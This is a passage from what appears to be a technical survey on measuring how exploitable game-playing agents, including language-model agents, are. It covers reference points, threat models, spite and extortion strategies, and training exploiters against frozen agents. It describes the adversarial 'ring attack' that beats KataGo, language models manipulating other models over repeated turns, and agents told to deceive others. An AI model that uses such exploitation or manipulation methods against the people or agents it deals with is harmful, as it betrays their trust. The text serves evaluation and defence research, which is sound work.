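An agent can also count as exploited when measured by gain but not when measured by loss. The partner that alternates against tit-for-two-tats earns 4.05 a round where tit-for-tat would earn 3, a gain of 1.05. The agent earns 1.42, which is more than the guaranteed 1, so its loss is −0.42. Calling this agent safe would be odd when its partner earns almost three times as much. Saying that it should have refused to cooperate would also be wrong, since always defecting would earn more only because this partner doesn't retaliate. A report that gives both gain and loss lets the reader see what happened.

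### Why the zero point must be stated

Other reference strategies are possible, and they change the results. The next table shows the exploiter's gain for the same three agents and the same best responses, with only the zero point altered:

| Zero point | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What tit-for-tat earns against the agent | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| What always-cooperate earns against it | 2 | 0 | 1 |
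| What a copy of the agent earns against it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What always-defect earns against it | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| The guaranteed payoff of 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If we measure exploitability relative to what a partner earns by always defecting, the unconditional cooperator seems impossible to exploit and tit-for-tat seems the most exploitable of the three. The 1.6 in the tit-for-tat row is the 3 points a partner earns by cooperating minus the 1.4 it earns by always defecting. The formula therefore counts the reward for cooperating as exploitation.

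Mukobi and colleagues use the third row's zero point, which means they subtract what the same seat earns when copies of the agent fill all seven seats. If no single player can gain by departing from what the others expect, the players are in a Nash equilibrium and the true exploitability by this measure is exactly zero. The disadvantage is that an agent that plays badly with its own copies gets a low zero point, so ordinary competent play by a partner counts as exploitation. This is a concern here because many of the models did no better in the game than random players.

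Tit-for-tat, which Lee and colleagues use as their reference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, never finishes a match with more points than its partner. Its payoff against an agent is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a partner can get from that agent without exploiting it. But in Coins or a negotiation, researchers first have to construct a counterpart to tit-for-tat, and two teams may do so differently. The simplest precaution is to publish p(x\*, a) and p(r, a) as well as their difference, so that readers who prefer another baseline can recalculate.

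The continuation probability δ belongs in the report for the same reason. The gain against always-defect is 1 − δ, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.01 when the average match length rises from 10 rounds to 100. Tit-for-tat's gain is 0 only when δ is at least two-thirds. In matches that last two rounds on average (δ = 0.5), a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 3.33 a round from tit-for-tat, for a gain of 0.33.

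### A lower bound

True exploitability is the gain over the reference by the best of all permitted partners, but a tester has tried only some of them. Trying another partner can raise the highest score found but can't lower it, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain. For tit-for-two-tats, a tester who tried only always-cooperate and always-defect would measure a gain of 0, when the true gain is 1.05.

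An attack on a classifier gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while a search for ways to exploit an agent gives a lower bound on its exploitability. The direction differs only because high robust accuracy is good and high exploitability is bad. In both cases, a poor search makes the system look better than it is.

The rule doesn't cover the agent's loss when the exploiter seeks a high payoff for itself. Tit-for-two-tats gets 0.81 a round against always-defect, a loss of 0.19. Its loss is −0.42 against a partner that alternates, which is the better exploiter, so a more successful search gives a smaller loss here. Only a partner that sets out to harm the agent gives a lower bound on the most the agent could lose.

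An experiment by Mukobi and colleagues shows a similar split between what exploiters gain and what the other players lose. Computing the best response in their game was too hard, so they built an exploiter by hand. It played like the peaceful GPT-4 agent until the other players had mostly disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy trained for conquest, and disarmed again in time to collect points. A single exploiter profited from the other players. Two exploiters conquered more of the map, but the exploitability score fell because they had to divide the territory and the formula counted only the less successful one. A reader who saw only this score, which measures the exploiters' gain, would wrongly conclude that the agents resisted two exploiters better than one.

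Chance can also make the bound invalid. Mukobi and colleagues ran one game for each set of exploiters and reported the largest gain. They warn that their confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. The largest of several noisy results is probably partly luck, so it may exceed the exploiter's true average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the best exploiter on one batch of matches and measuring its gain on a new batch.

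### Exploitability in zero-sum games

Researchers who study poker have measured exploitability for much longer, and their games supply a zero point. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Every such game with a finite number of positions has a value, the average result when both play perfectly. One player can guarantee at least this result, and the other can prevent anything better. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of player i as:

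δᵢ = vᵢ\* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ))

The first term is the value of the game to that player, and the second is what its policy πᵢ earns against the best response b(πᵢ). The difference is the agent's loss, with the value of the game as the guaranteed payoff. The opponent earns the negative of what the player earns, so the opponent's gain above its own value of the game is the same number. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts 1 and the value is 0, a player who always shows rock loses 1 a game to an opponent who always shows paper, so the gain and the loss are both 1.

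A game may favour one seat. Rudolph and colleagues calculated the values of five games, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks. With perfect play, its first player averages 0.67 a game, where a win is 1, so an opponent who averages 0.67 from the first seat hasn't exploited the agent. The usual remedy is to measure a best response's score in each seat and average the two. One seat's advantage is the other's disadvantage, so the game's value cancels out of the average and doesn't need to be calculated.

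Social dilemmas lack such a zero point because the players can earn more together than their guaranteed payoffs add up to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 point a round, but together they can earn 6. No theorem determines how much of the remaining 4 points a partner may take before it counts as an exploiter. This is why always-cooperate has a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, and why the tester has to choose a reference strategy.

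In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) give a recent example of the zero-sum practice. They trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit occurs in everyone's hidden hands combined. In the three-player version, they froze Solly at various stages of its training and, for each seat, trained a new opponent against two copies of it. Out of a possible 2 per round, the opponents earned about 1.0 against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against the later versions. Winnings always sum to zero, so three copies of Solly would average zero over the seats, and the 0.25 is how much more the opponents earned than a copy would have.

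Dewey and colleagues call their score a lower bound, because a better exploiter may exist. They tried an opponent with a larger network, which earned no more. In the two-player version, the trained opponent won 12 dollars per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players won 4 dollars, with a standard error of 10, but they played only 100 hands, which is too few to tell whether they were weaker exploiters.

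Testing an agent against the best available opponent is a poor substitute for testing it against an opponent trained to exploit it. Timbers and colleagues played a nearly optimal strategy for Leduc poker, a very small poker game, against an agent trained for a short time. The strategy won 0.72 a game, while the best response to the agent would have won 2.39 a game on average over the two seats. A nearly optimal player guards against being exploited but makes no special effort to exploit others.

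Exploitability also has a maximum, so agents of different strength can get the same score. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns both score the maximum, because each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues suggest recording how much training an exploiter needs, which would distinguish the two.

### When the best response can be computed exactly

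Freezing an agent turns a two-player game into a problem for one player, because the agent then behaves like any other part of the environment. If the problem is small enough, we can solve it exactly. Against tit-for-tat, only two situations matter to a partner: tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. Let W₁ and W₂ be the most points that a partner can expect from each situation until the match ends:

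W₁ = max(3 + 0.9·W₁, 5 + 0.9·W₂)

W₂ = max(0 + 0.9·W₁, 1 + 0.9·W₂)

In each line, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. The solution is W₁ = 30 and W₂ = 27. Defecting would give 29.3 in the first situation and 25.3 in the second, so cooperating is better in both. No partner can average more than 30 points against tit-for-tat, whatever its strategy and however much it remembers.

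This is the counterpart of certified robustness, which means proved lower bounds on robust accuracy. Those bounds are often loose, while an exact best response gives the true exploitability.

The same method works for agents with longer memories. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, if an agent looks only at its partner's last n moves, the partner has a best response that depends only on those same moves and never randomises. Tit-for-two-tats looks at the last two moves, so there are 16 rules to check, not counting the opening moves. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) relies on a related result by Press and Dyson, that a partner gains nothing by remembering more than one round against an agent that remembers only one. These results concern one known agent, but Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found in *Using a theory of mind to find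 best responses to memory-one strategies* that strategies limited to one round of memory can do worse than longer-memory strategies when they face several opponents.

Exploitability can be computed exactly in some fairly large games. Rudolph and colleagues released programs for five zero-sum games, each with between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and the programs find an agent's exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. The agent can be a neural network. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries its network in every situation of the game, stores the probability of each move, and computes the best response to the stored table. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exact computation works only if the situations fit in memory and the program can go through the whole game. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit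 Texas hold'em at the edge of what is feasible. It has about 10¹⁴ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁶⁰ in the no-limit version.

For larger games, a proof about an agent's design can sometimes replace computation. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that even an all-knowing partner does best by cooperating with their tit-for-tat agent while the agent is cooperating, provided that the partner loses enough when cooperation ends. The most the partner can gain by departing from cooperation once, divided by the discount factor, must be smaller than the difference between its payoffs from lasting cooperation and lasting defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the first value is 2/0.9, or about 2.2 points, and the second is 20, so the condition holds easily. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows the cooperative and selfish policies and their consequences exactly. The agent they trained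 for Coins only approximates them, so the proof doesn't guarantee its safety.

In some repeated games, an exact answer is impossible in principle. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) concerns games in which a computer program can play a strategy to which no program can play a best response. For language models, the practical obstacle is the number of possible conversations. A model's next move can depend on every word so far, and a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms. A tester could shrink the problem by showing the model only the result of the previous round and allowing it only to cooperate or defect. The model would then face five situations, the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The tester could estimate how often the model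 cooperates in each and compute the best response to those five numbers. The result would be exact apart from sampling error, but it would apply only to the model under that prompt and could greatly understate how exploitable the same model is in open conversation.

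## Stating what the exploiter knows, may do and wants

An exploitability score means little unless the tester says what the exploiter could do, because a language model may be easier to exploit in open conversation than in a test with two permitted moves. Researchers in adversarial machine learning call such a statement a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the network itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates from different threat models.

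### Why a partner's behaviour has no pixel budget

The 8/255 budget limits the attacker and, because it should leave the true label unchanged, also settles what counts as an error.

No limit on a partner's behaviour has this property, because the best response depends on how the partner would have reacted to moves the agent didn't make. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round, first with a partner that always cooperates and then with a grim trigger, which defects forever once the agent defects. The two partners make the same moves, so the distance between them is zero by any measure of what the agent observes. Yet the best response is to defect in every round against the first partner and to cooperate with the second.

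A budget can limit something other than the size of a change. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the attacker can change how the malicious program looks but must preserve what it does. The label "malware" stays correct because the program is still harmful. Nothing comparable stays fixed when a partner changes its strategy, so testers of agents have to limit the partner in other ways.

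The loosest limit on what an exploiter may do is the rules of the game. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) let attackers play any legal move. That works in Go because one side wins and the other loses. The same limit excludes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma and very little in a negotiation, where almost any text is legal. Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing the fixed label with the requirement that an agent not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. This requirement is useful where people can recognise a blunder, but they may disagree about whether a concession in a negotiation was a mistake.

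A tester can also limit the number of rounds, and should then say whether the partner knows when the match will end. In a match of exactly ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a partner that knows the length can cooperate nine times and defect in the last round. It earns 32 points instead of 30, a gain of 0.2 a round. If the match continues with probability 0.9 after each round, the average length is the same but the gain is 0. A limit on rounds also doesn't restrict what the partner learned beforehand. A partner that has played a thousand practice matches against a copy of the agent doesn't need to spend rounds probing it.

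Training compute measures this preparation. Tseng and colleagues count an agent as more robust if an attacker needs more compute to train an opponent that beats it. But that shows how hard an exploit is to find, not how hard it is to use. A human expert could reproduce the attacks their programs found, and anyone can be taught in one sentence to alternate between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-two-tats.

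A query limit caps how often the exploiter may ask the agent for a move. It is more realistic than a limit on compute because the company that runs the model can enforce it. But it does not account for what an exploiter can learn from similar agents. If two companies build their agents on the same public model, an exploiter can practise on one without using any queries to the other.

When partners can talk, the tester must also specify which messages they may send. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran tournaments between strategies written in ordinary language and banned secret handshakes, phrases that allied strategies use only to recognise each other. That ban still lets a partner promise to cooperate and then defect. A ban on lying would require a judge and would exclude much of the exploitation that users worry about. Testers may want to forbid messages that pose as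 instructions from the agent's owner, because these test the agent's security more than its bargaining. But real exploiters will send such messages, so a score obtained under that rule is too favourable a forecast of how the agent will do in real use.

Croce and colleagues can state the attacker's limit as one number for a whole leaderboard, but a report on an agent has to list several limits. The report can still fix and publish them before the test, but unlike on the leaderboard, an exploiter's success within those limits is not necessarily the agent's error.

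### Weights, outputs and past play

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sorts attackers by their access, from white-box, with full knowledge of the model and its defences, to no-box, with no knowledge and no direct access. Most tests of classifiers are white-box, since the strongest attacks give the most accurate estimate of robustness. Carlini and colleagues base this practice on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still keep a secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Random choices made afresh for each input can also be kept secret. So if an agent randomises, the exploiter may know its probabilities but not its next draw.

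In a repeated game, it is useful to distinguish exploiters by whether they have access to the agent's weights, its outputs or only its past play. An exploiter with the weights can compute how a small change in its own message would alter the agent's next move. An exploiter with access to outputs can put the agent in any situation and see how it responds. The Go attackers had this access, and could query the other program's network on positions that had never come up in the game. An exploiter that sees only past play, like the learning agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, has to work out the agent's strategy from the moves so far.

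Learning through play can lower both sides' scores. If the agent under test is a grim trigger, a partner that defects in the first round to see what happens loses at least 16 of the 30 points it could have had. If the partner keeps defecting, the agent loses 21 of its own 30. Both would have done better if the partner could have read the agent's rule before the match.

### How a readable strategy can make cooperation possible

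A classifier can't benefit from an attacker's knowledge in this way. An attacker who knows the weights can ignore them, so extra knowledge never raises the lowest accuracy the attacker can force. Robustness against an attacker with full knowledge therefore implies robustness against one with less, so Carlini and colleagues can recommend white-box tests alone.

Part of this reasoning holds for games. When the agent is frozen, extra knowledge can't reduce the most a partner can earn. But the partner may earn more by cooperating, and then the agent gains too.

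The effect is most striking in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) supposes that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1 point, so neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. If the programs couldn't read each other, they couldn't tell a copy from a defector and the argument would fail. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee had described the same program in 1984, and Howard and Rubinstein did so later.

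Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any result the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, as long as each player gets at least the score the other could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that score is 1 point, so the theorem also covers unfair results. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, the first averages 1.5 points and the second 4, and a pair of programs can sustain this result. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

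The copy test is also very fragile because it compares text instead of behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. No partner could exploit the program, and a tester who paired it only with its own copies would find perfect cooperation, but it would cooperate with almost no one else.

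*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the copy test with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The theorem therefore guarantees that the proof exists, even if the two programs are written differently.

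Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Such a program always gets at least 1 point, so the agent's loss is never positive. Their second program, PrudentBot, is unexploitable and cooperates with FairBot, but it defects against a program that always cooperates. Only a separate cooperation score would show that it exploits such naive partners.

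*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) offers a simpler repair, a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Without this randomness, two such programs would simulate each other endlessly. If the probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. But always-defect now earns an average of 1.2 points against this program instead of 1.

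Experimental results are less encouraging than the theory. Glass describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and moved at random. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites an earlier study in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to cooperate.

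In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, language-model agents wrote programs to play ten-round matches, and each saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Agents told to deceive took points from agents told not to exploit anyone, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the amount as moderate. Readable code may not explain this, because after the first match the programs made much less use of each other's code while playing.

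Glass's own tournament gives clearer support. In each round, a language model read two strategies and decided whether the first would split a sum equally with the second or keep it all. The strategy that always kept everything came last of nine, because only the strategy that always shared would share with it. But the other seven strategies' choices depended on the other player's text or behaviour. A selfish strategy would do very well among unconditional sharers.

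Knowledge about the partner can also prevent cooperation. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* learned to cooperate when they had to infer who their partner was. When the researchers told them at the start of each match, they ended up defecting against each other. According to the researchers, adapting during a match had led the agents to cooperate, and they no longer needed to adapt once they were told who their partner was.

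A threat model for agents has to cover both what the exploiter can see of the agent and what the agent can see of the exploiter. To measure the exploiter's gain, the tester can follow the white-box convention and give the exploiter full access, since this worst case also covers exploiters who know less. The cooperation score has no such worst case, so the tester has to measure it at each level of access that the agent will encounter in use.

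### Partners that want profit and partners that want harm

Some attackers want a classifier to give any wrong label, while others want a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious program. Either way, the attacker succeeds exactly when the classifier fails. By contrast, most exploiters in a social dilemma want points for themselves, and cooperating may be the best way to get them.

How much tit-for-tat loses to a partner depends on what the partner wants. With a continuation probability of 0.9, a partner that wants profit does best by cooperating in every round, so tit-for-tat loses nothing. A partner that wants to harm tit-for-tat defects in every round and holds it to 0.9 points a round, a loss of 0.1.

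The same calculation works for other payoffs. Let S be the lowest payoff, which a lone cooperator gets, and P the second lowest, which both players get for mutual defection. The first round makes up a share 1 − δ of an average match, where δ is the continuation probability. Tit-for-tat gets S in that round and P in the rest:

agent's loss = P − [(1 − δ)·S + δ·P] = (1 − δ)(P − S)

For the usual payoffs this is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Over a whole match of any length, the loss is P − S, or 1 point, because tit-for-tat is exploited only once. The formula assumes that constant defection does the most harm, which is true as long as the highest payoff exceeds P by at least δ(P − S). Here it exceeds P by 4, well above the required 0.9. If it exceeded P by less than that, a partner could do more damage by repeatedly getting tit-for-tat to cooperate again and then defecting.

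The table shows what each kind of partner achieves against four frozen agents, in average points per round:

| Frozen agent | Profit-seeker earns | Agent then earns | Harm-seeker earns | Agent then earns | Agent's loss to harm-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4.05 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
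| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A test with only a profit-seeker would miss that tit-for-tat can fall below its guaranteed payoff. With only a harm-seeker, tit-for-two-tats would look nearly as safe as tit-for-tat (0.81 against 0.9), although a profit-seeker can earn almost three times as much as tit-for-two-tats does. A report should give both results. Adding the harm-seeker takes little extra design work, since the tester only has to train the exploiter to lower the agent's points instead of raising its own.

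The harm-seeker's result holds whatever the partner's motive, so no partner can leave tit-for-tat with less than 0.9 points a round on average. The table also shows that a partner that harms tit-for-tat gives up 1.6 points a round that it could have had by cooperating.

### Spite, threats and extortion

Perhaps few partners would accept that loss to harm the agent. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that a general wish to inflict large losses on others is rare among humans. If the same is true of AI agents, the harm-seeker's score applies to a partner that the agent will hardly ever meet.

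They also give reasons to expect some spite in AI systems. Training agents in a group and keeping the one with the highest score rewards agents for lowering the others' scores. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to choose how many points they and another model would get from a set of options. Some gave up points of their own to reduce the other model's advantage. The prompts told the models whether they were ahead or behind, which may have encouraged this, and nothing of value depended on the points.

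A better reply to the objection is that a partner can profit from harm. Macé and colleagues describe spite as a possible commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they are more likely to give in to its demands. A partner that threatens tit-for-tat with permanent defection is threatening to take away 2.1 of the 3 points a round that tit-for-tat would earn from cooperation. The harm-seeker's score therefore measures the size of the threat, even if no partner carries it out.

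Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how a fixed strategy can build in such a threat. An extortion strategy makes its player's average payoff above mutual defection a fixed multiple of the partner's. With the usual payoffs and a factor of 3, the two averages satisfy this equation whatever the partner does:

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

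One strategy that achieves this depends only on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the partner defected, 7/26 after it defected and the partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Under the equation, a partner can raise its own average only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. The partner's best response is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner always defects instead, both average 1 point.

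As with tit-for-two-tats, this exploitation shows up in the exploiter's gain but not in the agent's loss. An agent that learns to give in has a loss of −0.91, while the extortioner earns 0.73 more from it than tit-for-tat would.

Tit-for-tat doesn't give in. Press and Dyson point out that it belongs to the same family of strategies, with a factor of 1, so it forces the two averages to be equal. Against an extortioner, the only equal averages that also satisfy the equation above are 1 and 1. The extortioner gains nothing, but tit-for-tat loses the benefits of cooperation. Refusing helps the agent only if the extortioner notices and lowers its demand. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the agent only loses points by refusing.

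These results are for matches that go on indefinitely, but *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the analysis to games with a discount factor, which has the same effect as a continuation probability. Extortion also worked on people in the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. When the matches were long and the human players knew they faced a computer, more than half of the extortionate computer players ended up averaging more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

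Spiteful partners may be rare, which is a good reason not to average the two results into one score. The result against a profit-seeking partner is the better guide to everyday use, and the result against a spiteful partner shows how much damage a threat could do.

### A model threat model

The table below gives a threat model for a test of a language-model agent in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The limits and the claim are examples that a tester would adjust to the agent's intended use. Carlini and colleagues ask critics to stay within the limits stated for a defence. By that rule, an exploiter that exceeds the 0.2 in the last row refutes the claim only if it stays within the rows above. One that sends longer messages than the table allows may reveal a real weakness without refuting the claim.

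| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Game | Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The match continues with probability 0.9 after each round, and neither player knows in advance when it will end. |
| Agent | The model's weights, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed, and its memory starts empty in each match. |
| Moves and messages | The exploiter may cooperate or defect in any round and send up to 50 words before each move. It may lie, but may not pose as the agent's owner. |
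| Preparation | The exploiter may train for up to 100,000 matches against the agent, using no more than 500 hours on one graphics processor. |
| What the exploiter knows | It has the agent's weights and prompt, but not the agent's random draws. A second set of results covers exploiters that see only past play. |
| What the agent knows | It sees the moves and messages of the current match. It doesn't know who the partner is and can't read the partner's strategy. |
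| What the exploiter wants | One exploiter trains to maximise its own points, and another trains to minimise the agent's points. |
| Claim | No exploiter within these limits averages over 0.2 points a round more than tit-for-tat would earn from the agent, or holds the agent below 0.8 points a round. |

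## Searching for exploiters and showing that the search was strong enough

A tester who checks an agent that plays tit-for-two-tats may begin with a partner that defects in every round. With the usual payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9, this partner gets 5 points in each of the first two rounds and 1 in every later one. A match reaches its third round with probability 0.81 and then lasts ten more rounds on average:

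5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 10 = 17.6

This is 1.76 points a round, less than the 3 from cooperating, so the agent looks safe.

But a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on. Two rounds are worth 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 points, and the match reaches the next two with probability 0.81:

7.7 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 40.5

That is 4.05 points a round, a gain of 1.05. When the agent is a neural network or a language model, the tester usually has to search for such a partner and then show that the search would have found an exploit if there was one.

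### Training an exploiter against a frozen agent

The usual way to search is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out moves and makes the ones that led to more points more likely. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the agent's weights, prompt and sampling settings. The agent may still adapt to what happens within a match, as the frozen agent in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* did, as long as its memory starts empty in the next one.
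2. Train a new exploiter against it. Only the exploiter learns, and its reward is its own points.
3. Repeat the training from several different starting points.
4. Save copies of each exploiter along the way and plot their gain against the compute used so far.
5. Choose the copy with the highest gain and measure that gain again on new matches.
6. Do all of this a second time with exploiters whose reward is to lower the agent's points.

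*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a short version of this to agents for a competitive two-player game. It holds each agent fixed, trains an exploiter with a standard algorithm until the exploiter stops improving, and repeats this with three random seeds. Against one agent, the exploiter won 96% of games on one side and 91% on the other. It won more than half its games against every agent in the comparison.

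Three starting points may be too few. If each training run has a one-in-four chance of finding an exploit, three runs will all miss it 42% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 6% of the time. For attacks on classifiers, Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well. Some runs should also begin from scratch, because an exploiter already trained to beat a similar agent gets started quickly but tends to find variations on the exploits it already uses.

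The plot in step 4 shows whether the tester stopped too early. For example, when *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained an exploiter against the frozen language model GPT-OSS-120B, the exploiter began to profit only after about 50 training steps. A tester who stopped after 40 training steps would have reported that the model could not be exploited. If the curve is still rising when the compute runs out, the report should include it so that readers can see that a larger search would probably find a stronger exploiter.

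Searching also takes a lot of computation, so there is reason to compute the best response exactly wherever possible. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues needed 30 microseconds for the exact calculation and 150 seconds for their learned exploiter, about five million times as long. For chess and Go, where an exact calculation isn't feasible, they used 68 specialised chips for a day.

### How exploiters beat a superhuman Go program

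Much of the best evidence on how a search for exploiters succeeds or fails comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go is not a social dilemma, because one player's win is the other's loss, but finding an exploiter is the same problem.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary that played only against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It started with random weights and would almost always have lost to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers began with early, weaker versions and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold.

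The adversary first learned to trick KataGo, playing without look-ahead search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and ran the same attack again. This time the adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring, which KataGo did not anticipate. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength after training with less than 14% of KataGo's compute. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

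Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. A tester who judged KataGo by its results against strong opponents would have had no reason to suspect that such weak players could beat it.

A tester should also look at how an exploiter wins. The early-pass trick depends on the scoring rules for computer Go, and so does an exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in a different Go program. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and counted the game as a win for the program. A tester may learn more about the scoring than about the agent from an exploit like this. The same could happen in a negotiation game if, say, the software awards everything to one side when the other sends a badly formatted offer.

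KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, so anyone who tested it with only the published attack would have concluded that the defence worked. Tseng and colleagues continued training the adversary against the defended program. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and the extra training took 8% of the compute used for the defence. It still used a slightly changed version of the ring attack. They started another exploiter from an early version of the original adversary so that it would explore more widely. This exploiter found a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and it won 91% of games at a moderate level of search.

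Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence. For nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The final program lost a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had already played. But the adversary from the last round beat it in up to 90% of games, using 26% of the program's training compute. A new adversary, which had never played the intermediate programs, won 81% of games using less than 5% of the program's training compute.

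These win rates depend heavily on how many positions the program searches before each move. The figure of 27% in the next table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the others from Tseng and colleagues:

| Defended program | Exploiter | Positions searched per move | Exploiter wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack after further training | 4,096 | 65% |
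| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack after further training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Later version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences did make exploitation harder, particularly when the program had time to search. Language models can also reason more or less before they answer, so a report should give the exploiter's gain at each reasoning setting that will be available to users.

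Some programs in the nine rounds also looked more robust than they were. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the programs they had trained against, but the adversary from round nine beat all the earlier programs, even when those programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. It is therefore worth running each new exploiter against agents that earlier exploiters failed to beat, and correcting those agents' scores where necessary.

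Later work on language models has found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive opponents. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models try to manipulate other language models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in at most 1% of cases with their first message. When they could see the reply and try again, for up to 15 rounds, they succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0% of cases, depending on the defending model.

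Not every agent can be exploited. Any Go program has weaknesses, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. But in a social dilemma, the best response to an agent may be to cooperate, as it is against tit-for-tat, and then a perfect search finds a gain of zero. A broken search also finds zero, so that result alone doesn't show that the agent can't be exploited.

### Checks on the strength of the search

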